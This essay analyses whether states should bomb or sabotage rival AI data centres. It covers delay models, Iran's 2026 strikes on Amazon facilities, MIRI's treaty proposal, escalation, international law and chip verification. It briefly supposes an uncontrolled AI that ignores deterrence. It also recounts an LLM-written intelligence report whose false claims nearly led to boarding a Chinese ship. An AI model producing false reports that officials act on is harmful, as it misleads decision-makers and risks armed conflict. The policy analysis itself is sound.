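Fearon concludes that neither a sudden "wonder weapon" nor a shift in the balance of power is likely enough to justify pre-emptive attacks. His argument about conquest is convincing, but he says he has no considered view on the danger from AI systems that act on their own. A nuclear arsenal offers no protection against that danger, because an AI that nobody controls might not care about retaliation. His argument also doesn't help if leaders reject it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that even unjustified fears of a disarming strike could make governments quick to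 fire in a crisis.

Threatening to retaliate against the attacker's data centres might not deter a country that is losing the race. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, compares such a country to a chess player who gives up a rook to take a queen. A covert attack may also require so few resources that a government would try it even with little chance of success.

But Mueller also gives reasons why China might not want to attack. Its leaders may prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. They may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is set on racing to superintelligence. Mazarr argues that even a government that wanted to attack would have no obvious point at which to do it.

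### How long an attack would delay AI

Most estimates of what an attack on data centres would achieve are informal. One exception is a 2026 model that simulates attacks on the computers the United States and China use for AI. It combines a forecast of the growth in AI chips, each country's share of them, and an estimate of how quickly software improves. It compares how long a country would take to reach superintelligence with and without an attack.

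| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| On data centres, once | little delay, even if it destroys 90% of the country's AI computers |
| On chip production | a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much less if the attack comes late |
| On both | a similar peak, but later attacks remain more effective |
| On both, and then repeatedly on new computers | the longest delay |

Attacks on AI facilities are estimated to delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years overall, but by no more than three years if they come in the last year before it would otherwise arrive. Even a limited campaign would involve striking dozens of targets in a country with nuclear weapons.

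Destroying existing computers has so little effect because the next year's additions are larger than everything built before. After an attack, a government could also take over the surviving computers and give them to its leading AI company. In the model, that company receives nine tenths of the surviving computers and of all those built later, and stops using any of them to serve customers.

Suppose a country's AI computing power triples every year, its leading company has a fifth of it, and that company will reach superintelligence once it has three times its current computing power. That would normally take a year. This example leaves out software improvements.

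| What the attacker destroys | Delay if the company keeps its one-fifth share | Delay if it then gets nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of existing computers | 3 months | none; it finishes 7 months early |
| The same, and 90% of the next year's additions | 7 months | 1 month |
| The same, and 90% of all later additions | 25 months | 9 months |

In the first row, the attack speeds up the company because the government responds by giving it computers that other companies were using. The 2026 model gives a similar result for some of the weaker attacks. A country that has already pooled its computers can't offset an attack this way. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will concentrate its computers in very large clusters anyway, to make up for having fewer. An attack on China might then cause a delay closer to the one in the middle column.

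An attack would also be harder for China than for the United States. In the model, China has about 14 per cent of the world's AI computing power, falling to 9 per cent by the time of the attack. It would therefore have to destroy much more than the United States would, with armed forces that have less reach. China also relies on foreign chips, so attacking the American supply would damage its own.

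### If the victim stops racing

All these estimates assume that the victim keeps racing and spends whatever it takes to rebuild. If it gives up or agrees to a treaty, an attack could achieve much more. Investors might also refuse to fund new data centres that an enemy could bomb, insurers might refuse to cover them, and the government might not replace that money. But a breakthrough that let developers train the same AI with far fewer chips would shorten the delay.

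The assumption best fits a reckless developer, who would put all remaining resources into the project after an attack. This is also the adversary that might seem to justify attacking. A more cautious government might stop after being attacked, but it might also have stopped in return for inspections or a promise of mutual restraint.

A delay is useful only if something reduces the danger in the meantime. Suppose each extra year brings a 10 per cent chance of an agreement or a technical solution that removes the danger for good. A two-year delay then makes s about 19 per cent. With w at 40 per cent and D at 1,000, the expected benefit is 76, which exceeds the cost of 50. If the attack makes the two governments so hostile that the yearly chance falls to 5 per cent, the benefit drops to 39 and the attack is no longer worthwhile.

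There is good reason to expect such hostility. The attacked state would probably move its AI work to protected sites under military control and concentrate on weapons to prevent another attack. Its researchers would have less time for safety and less contact with colleagues abroad. Attacking earlier would gain more time, but the evidence for attacking would be weaker, as it is with nuclear programmes.

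### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), damaged sites in both countries were still mostly offline more than six months later. Amazon told its customers to move their data to other regions and gave no date for completing repairs. Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026) reports that some customers lost data permanently.

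Iran attacked again in July. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had fired cruise missiles at what they called Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain (TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026)). By then both sides were also attacking roads, bridges and desalination plants.

Iran described the attacks as retaliation. The statement quoted in Williams's *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed* (2026) says the July attack was a response to American strikes on civilian infrastructure at Darkhovin, in south-western Iran. *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, also calls the whole campaign retaliation. It says the damage is beyond repair, which is a stronger claim than the Hindustan Times makes and serves Iran's interest in looking effective.

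None of these statements mentions slowing the development of AI. The data centres provided computing and storage to ordinary businesses, in countries that were not leading AI development. Iran wanted to punish the United States and its partners during an ongoing war. A government trying to stop a superintelligence project would have to attack the developer's own territory, probably in peacetime, and destroy most of its computing power. The strikes fit a possibility Mueller noted in 2025, that AI facilities might come under attack in a war about something else.

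The attacks show that cheap drones can put a large data centre out of service for months. They do not contradict the 2026 model, which estimates how quickly a country can replace its total computing power, not how quickly it can repair one building. Amazon was able to move its customers to working data centres in other regions, but there would be far less spare capacity after an attack on most of a country's data centres.

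The drone attacks also provide some evidence on whether investors would keep building. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a huge data-centre complex in the Emirates and eventually to take a fifth of its capacity. By September it still had not signed a lease, and the deal appeared to have stalled. If the attacks were the reason, a few drones delayed plans for far more computing power than they destroyed. But OpenAI has not explained the delay, and a company can build in another country more easily than a government can abandon a project it thinks its survival depends on.

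### Data centres compared with nuclear sites

The largest data centres are easier to find than a secret enrichment plant, but it is much harder to tell what they are used for. A plant that enriches uranium to 90 per cent has few peaceful uses, whereas the same chips can train a dangerous AI one month and run a shopping website the next. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that this makes AI a poor candidate for traditional arms control, because inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets. Some researchers reply that an all-out superintelligence project would look quite different from commercial AI. Even if it did, an attacker might not be able to tell them apart until late in the project.

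| | Nuclear weapons programme | Advanced AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the site | hard if it is small or underground | easier for the largest data centres |
| Knowing its purpose | often possible from the equipment and material | hard, because ordinary businesses use the same chips |
| Replacing the equipment | slow, unless the country makes its own | fast while chip production continues |
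| What a few survivors can do | a small stock of enriched uranium may be enough for a bomb | a few computers slow the project, but one copy of a finished model is enough |
| Spread of know-how | specialists, much of it secret | thousands of engineers and a large published literature |

After a partly successful strike, a little surviving uranium may be enough for a bomb, whereas a country left with a tenth of its AI computers would at least be slower to train its next model. But a developer can copy a trained model to another building or country, which would prevent the permanent data loss that some of Amazon's customers suffered. An attack on the original data centre would then deprive the developer of computers but not of the model.

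Bombing cannot remove what engineers know, as the attacks on Iraq and Iran showed. AI developers would also have an advantage over nuclear scientists, because they can keep improving their software on whatever computers survive. Each improvement reduces the number of chips they need, and so the number of data centres they have to rebuild.

To make an attack less tempting, Burdette and Demelash recommend that countries disperse and protect their data centres and build spare ones. In the first example above, these measures lowered s from 30 per cent to 5 per cent and made an attack pointless.

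## Should dangerous AI facilities be destroyed in advance?

The best-known proposal to bomb data centres is part of a plan for an international treaty. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide ban on training the most powerful AI systems. He wanted governments to shut down the largest computer clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use, and track every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

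### Enforcing a ban by force

Yudkowsky believes that a superintelligence built anywhere with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If so, a voluntary ban is not enough, because one developer who disbelieves the danger could kill the people of every country that obeyed it. Threatening to punish him afterwards is useless, since nobody would be left to do it, so he has to be stopped beforehand. A data centre with tens of thousands of chips is a large, fixed target, and the countries enforcing the ban could announce in advance that they would bomb it with conventional weapons, giving the developer time to stop. If he believed them and wanted to keep his data centre, they would never have to attack.

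Yudkowsky also wrote that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of one. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, but he said it was not. An argument in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) helps explain this priority. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for a very long time.

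In 2025 MIRI researchers drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Inspectors would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The draft provides for "protective actions" against anyone who seems about to build superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, say that the members must be ready to destroy a data centre as a last resort, even if its owner has nuclear weapons.

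By a rough calculation, these limits would give the members time to demand an inspection and impose sanctions before they considered bombing. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring is not much of a danger. A secret cluster of 10,000 would pass the limit in three days but would need about four years to match the largest training runs of 2025, which used roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. Faster chips and better algorithms would shorten that time.

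MIRI points out that the plan depends on outsiders being able to detect progress towards superintelligence and interrupt it early enough. It also depends on governments agreeing to the ban, and MIRI's researchers accept that the political will for this does not exist yet.

### One state striking alone

Under Yudkowsky's treaty, the countries enforcing the ban would have to obey it too. A state that bombs a rival's data centres so it can build AGI first has a different aim, and if its own project is equally dangerous, the attack removes at most half of the danger.

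Jacob Stokes is the analyst, mentioned in the previous section, who recommended that Washington consider strikes on China. He is a former Obama administration official who works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), his CNAS study of how AGI could affect the US-China rivalry, makes nine recommendations. One is to hold an exercise exploring what would justify American action against a Chinese AGI project and what form it should take. Others are to create diplomatic channels with China, find better ways to track progress towards AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

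Some press coverage went much further than the study. TechRadar headlined its story *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, and an AI-generated summary in OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) described the study as suggesting strikes. The headline of The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) is more accurate, because an exercise might well lead officials to conclude that an attack would be a mistake.

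The headlines have some basis, because Stokes treats bombing as a real option. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to a French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

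Other parts of the study weaken the case for attacking. Stokes finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the main goal of Chinese AI developers, and may never be. He also argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because that country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power.

### Private violence

Yudkowsky has repeatedly rejected violence by individuals. He argues that an attack on one company or researcher would not stop the others, whereas a treaty could stop all of them. Private violence would also make governments less willing to listen to people who warn about AI. A developer can avoid a state's announced penalty by obeying the rule, but he cannot negotiate with an unknown number of strangers who each decide for themselves that he is too dangerous.

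The argument for bombing could still appeal to such people. Someone who is sure that a company will kill everyone may decide that no crime committed to stop it could be worse. Althaus and colleagues listed complete certainty and a willingness to use any means among the signs of fanaticism, and a person can have both while trying to save humanity.

### When would a strike be worth the risk?

The condition for a first strike, derived earlier, applies here too. Let r be the chance of an AI catastrophe if nobody attacks. Suppose the catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and a strike would remove a fifth of the danger, which is about what a two-year delay achieved in the previous section's example. If the strike has a 5 per cent chance of starting a war that would do 500 units of harm, its expected cost is 25. Striking pays when

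0.2 × r × 1,000 > 25

which means when r is above 12.5 per cent. All these numbers are illustrative, and people disagree about every one of them:

| Change to the example | Who might argue for it | Strike only if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 12.5% |
| The war would be as bad as the catastrophe | people who think an AI disaster would leave many survivors | 25% |
| The strike removes 5% of the danger, not 20% | people who expect the victim to rebuild quickly | 50% |
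| The chance of war is 25%, not 5% | people who expect a nuclear power to hit back | 62.5% |
| Both of the last two changes | people who expect both | never worthwhile |
| The catastrophe would do 100,000 of harm | people who count the loss of all future generations | 0.125% |

Estimates of r vary widely. Yudkowsky's is close to 100 per cent. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will exterminate humanity at over 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5 per cent. With the original values, someone should accept up to a 38 per cent chance of war if they think r is 95 per cent, 4 per cent if they think it is 10 per cent, and 2 per cent if they think it is 5 per cent. People who agree on how likely an attack is to cause a war can therefore disagree about whether to carry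 it out.

If extinction is as bad as the last row of the table assumes, a strike that makes it slightly more likely is also very bad. The row therefore supports attacking on slight suspicion less strongly than it seems to. Suppose r is 10 per cent and a strike removes a fifth of the danger, lowering r by two percentage points. If the strike also leads other developers to hurry and skip safety tests, and this adds two points, r is back at 10 per cent. For people who share Parfit's view, the most important question is therefore whether a strike would lower the risk of extinction at all. The chance of a war that most people would survive matters much less to them.

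The case for a strike by one state is weakest on the usefulness of the delay it would cause. The attacker would probably continue its own AI project, and the victim would probably resume its project under military control. A treaty that stopped everyone could make a delay much more useful, because researchers could spend it on safety without a rival catching up.

### Escalation

Any strike on the leading AI projects today would be an attack on the United States or China, both of which have nuclear weapons. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called bombing Chinese data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness".

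Supporters can reply that nuclear powers have attacked each other without using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan bombed each other's air bases in May 2025. These are useful precedents, but in each case both sides could stop without giving up anything essential. A government that sees its AI project as necessary for its survival would find it harder to accept losing it, and might expect the attacker to strike again.

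A country without nuclear weapons could not retaliate in the same way, and bombing its data centres would be more like Israel's raid on Syria. But few such countries are close to building superintelligence, and governments could probably stop them more safely by refusing to sell them chips.

### Mistaken intelligence

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce an intelligence report. The report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship but never boarded it.

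CNN revealed the incident on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quotes descriptions of the intelligence report as "entirely false" and as having "almost started a war". Biddle writes that the mistake could have led to human extinction, but that would have taken many more bad decisions, since China might have only protested the seizure of a cargo ship.

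The incident is still relevant because a false report nearly caused a military operation against a nuclear power. A boarding party would at least have discovered the mistake when it opened the containers, but an attacker that bombed a data centre might never find out what the chips there had been doing.

Officials would probably check the evidence more carefully before attacking a data centre than before boarding a ship, if they had time. But they would have less time if they believed a rival was weeks away from superintelligence, and analysts would probably be using AI to search for signs of it.

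A better reply is that a treaty would make the evidence simpler. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would only have to prove that a developer had more chips than permitted and had not declared them, not that it was building superintelligence. An innocent government could clear itself by letting the inspectors in, but innocent governments do not always let them in. Saddam obstructed inspectors for years and left the world unsure whether he had chemical and biological weapons, partly because he wanted Iran to fear them. When the United States invaded in 2003, he had no usable stockpile.

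### Hidden projects and lost trust

An attack would also lead other developers to hide their work. After Israel bombed a reactor that French technicians could watch, Iraq replaced it with a secret programme. An AI company might similarly divide its work among many smaller sites or move it into military bases.

A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city and gives off nearly all of it as heat, which satellites can detect. A developer could hide a project by spreading it over many sites, but the work would usually be slower because the chips must exchange data over longer distances. Supporters of strikes could therefore count this delay as a benefit of threatening them. However, the benefit shrinks as better software reduces the number of chips a project needs, and a hidden project is harder to inspect if the two sides later reach an agreement.

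Attacks can also destroy the trust that an agreement requires. Iran still refuses inspections of its bombed sites while it faces the threat of more attacks. But if most countries have already accepted a ban, a strike on a country that broke it could reassure the others that cheating will fail. Without a treaty, the attacked country has reason to think that the attacker's real concern is that a rival might win the AI race.

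### The law

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think a state may also use force to stop an attack that is about to happen. They often rely on a dispute that began in 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

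A data centre that might produce a dangerous AI in a year or two does not meet the test of an imminent threat. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a clear violation of the UN Charter. In 2002 the American government argued that the idea of an imminent threat had to change because an attack with modern weapons could come without visible preparation. The same argument could be made about an AI that improves itself in secret. But in 2004 a UN panel rejected preventive attacks by single states because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

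A treaty would only partly solve the legal problem. Its members could agree to inspections and penalties among themselves, but they would need the Security Council's authorization to bomb a country that had never joined. If the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France all belonged to the treaty, none of them would have much reason to veto an attack on an outsider. But any of the five could veto a resolution against itself.

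International law allows more in emergencies than these rules suggest. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began spilling oil. The Royal Air Force bombed the wreck to burn off what remained. The ship was registered in Liberia, but no government protested. The UN's legal experts later cited the case when they described "necessity", a plea that can excuse a state for breaking a rule to avert a grave and imminent danger. Britain was in danger without being attacked, as a state threatened by a careless AI developer might be. But bombing an abandoned ship is very different from bombing another country, and the plea does not excuse violations of the most basic rules, which most lawyers think include the ban on aggression.

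Even in a lawful war, an attacker may target a building only if it is a military objective, meaning that it contributes effectively to military action and that destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Otherwise it is a civilian object. Many data centres are hard to classify because they serve both military and civilian customers. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) notes that two important Pentagon networks use the same commercial servers and power supply as private industry. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an early attack in the 2026 war hit a data centre that processed bank transactions and that sources described as the main way of paying Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

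When a data centre does count as a military objective, the attacker must still compare the expected civilian harm with the military advantage. It is unclear whether lost data belongs in that comparison. The Drey Dossier's *The cloud is a battlefield* points out that the experts drafting the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law of cyber warfare, disagreed about whether data is a protected object. A strike that destroyed a city's medical records might therefore count for less in law than one that caused minor damage to its buildings.

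### The ethics of preventive war

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer allowed a state to strike first in some cases where the *Caroline* test would not. He argued that it may do so if an enemy has shown a clear intent to injure it and is actively preparing to act on that intent, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thought Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 met these conditions, but that an attack made only from fear that a neighbour was becoming too strong would not.

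A bid for superintelligence could meet Walzer's last condition, since a government that waits too long may lose its only chance to act. The first condition, an intent to injure, is much harder to establish. A country that plans to use superintelligence to dominate others may intend to injure them, but a developer who loses control of his AI doesn't intend to hurt anyone. Walzer's test was made for enemies and fits a reckless developer badly. People generally think it right to stop a drunk driver by force if nothing else will work, even though he means no harm. The case for bombing a reckless developer is weaker because outsiders disagree about whether he is dangerous, and because an attack would kill people who had no say in his project.

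David Luban argued in *Preventive War* (2004) that a general permission to fight preventive wars would make war too common, because any two rivals could each see the other as a growing threat. He made an exception for rogue states, meaning those with a violent ideology, a record of aggression and growing military power. This exception would cover some of the dictators discussed earlier, but not a peaceful country whose engineers are overconfident, though that country might be more likely to lose control of its AI.

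In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2004) proposed that a state planning a preventive attack should have to present its evidence to the Security Council beforehand and accept an impartial investigation afterwards, with penalties if its claims turned out to be false. If the Council was deadlocked, the state could turn to a coalition of democracies. This would discourage careless accusations, and it would have helped before the invasion of Iraq. But investigators could have great difficulty establishing what a destroyed AI project would have produced, and China would have little reason to respect a coalition of democracies' judgement of an American attack.

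### Is seeking dominance an act of aggression?

Rehman and colleagues called the threat to sabotage another state's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits the state trying to dominate everyone. In their view, pursuing total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, so sabotaging the attempt is self-defence. They concede that governments do not see it this way yet, but expect attitudes to change as the danger becomes clearer. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

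Existing law is against destroying dangerous AI facilities in advance. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted one. Building a powerful weapon, or a powerful AI, is therefore not an armed attack.

Their argument is stronger as a moral argument. If one state could disarm all the others overnight, they could not wait to be attacked before defending themselves. But the argument works only if outsiders can identify a bid for dominance. Governments and companies rarely announce that they seek dominance, and each can say that it is racing only because its rival is. If both believe this, each could call its own project defensive and the other's an act of war. The argument might then justify both sides in attacking, a legal version of what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

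Sabotage is coercive, as Rehman and colleagues argue, but a coercive act can also be defensive, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue. A treaty would help to settle whether a particular act of sabotage was defensive, because its members would have agreed in advance on what nobody may build.

### Verification

Any such agreement needs a way to check that the parties are keeping it. The number of advanced chips is the easiest thing to verify, because very few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. Governments could register each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre.

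Location verification could then help check that a chip stays where it was registered. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a signal that only that chip can answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, a chip that replies within four milliseconds must be within about 600 km of the server. This would show that a chip registered in California had not moved to Shanghai, but not what it was computing.

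To detect forbidden projects, inspectors could require developers to keep records of their training runs, then repeat small parts of the work to see whether the results match. They could check a random sample of chips. If a developer secretly used 10 per cent of its chips for a forbidden project, a sample of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would also need a reliable way to tell from a chip's records that something was wrong, and developers would want to protect their commercial and military secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja describe early work on these methods as promising, but no government has used them to enforce an agreement between rivals.

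Verification can provide earlier and better evidence, which gives other states time to try something milder than bombing, although it cannot stop a developer who throws the inspectors out. Other states could, for example, refuse to sell the developer more chips, spare parts and chip-making equipment. In the simulations described in the previous section, attacks on chip production caused a much longer delay than a single attack on data centres. An embargo could achieve part of that delay without killing anyone, if the developer's country could not make enough chips itself.

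The threat of force would probably remain, but MIRI suggests combining threats with rewards, such as a promise to share the benefits of AI. A good enough offer might persuade a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary, but it would not persuade one who wants a catastrophe. If such a developer somehow obtained enough chips, a strike might be the only way left to stop him. If a small group were hiding on the territory of a cooperative government, that government's police would be responsible for stopping it.

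### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China, whose agreement matters most, have only begun to talk about AI. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, as CNAS notes. The two governments planned to talk again in Washington in September. Stokes did not expect a breakthrough, and said beforehand that the best outcome would be for both sides to find the talks "constructive".

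Xi and President Biden had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement did not limit AI development or set up any inspections.

Neither government has announced a limit on training or agreed to let the other inspect its data centres, so the talks are a long way from MIRI's treaty. A channel for talks could be useful even before there is a treaty. If American analysts thought they had found a secret superintelligence project in China, or another suspicious ship, officials could ask Beijing about it before sending in the military. Chinese officials might lie, but they might also offer evidence that the Americans could check.
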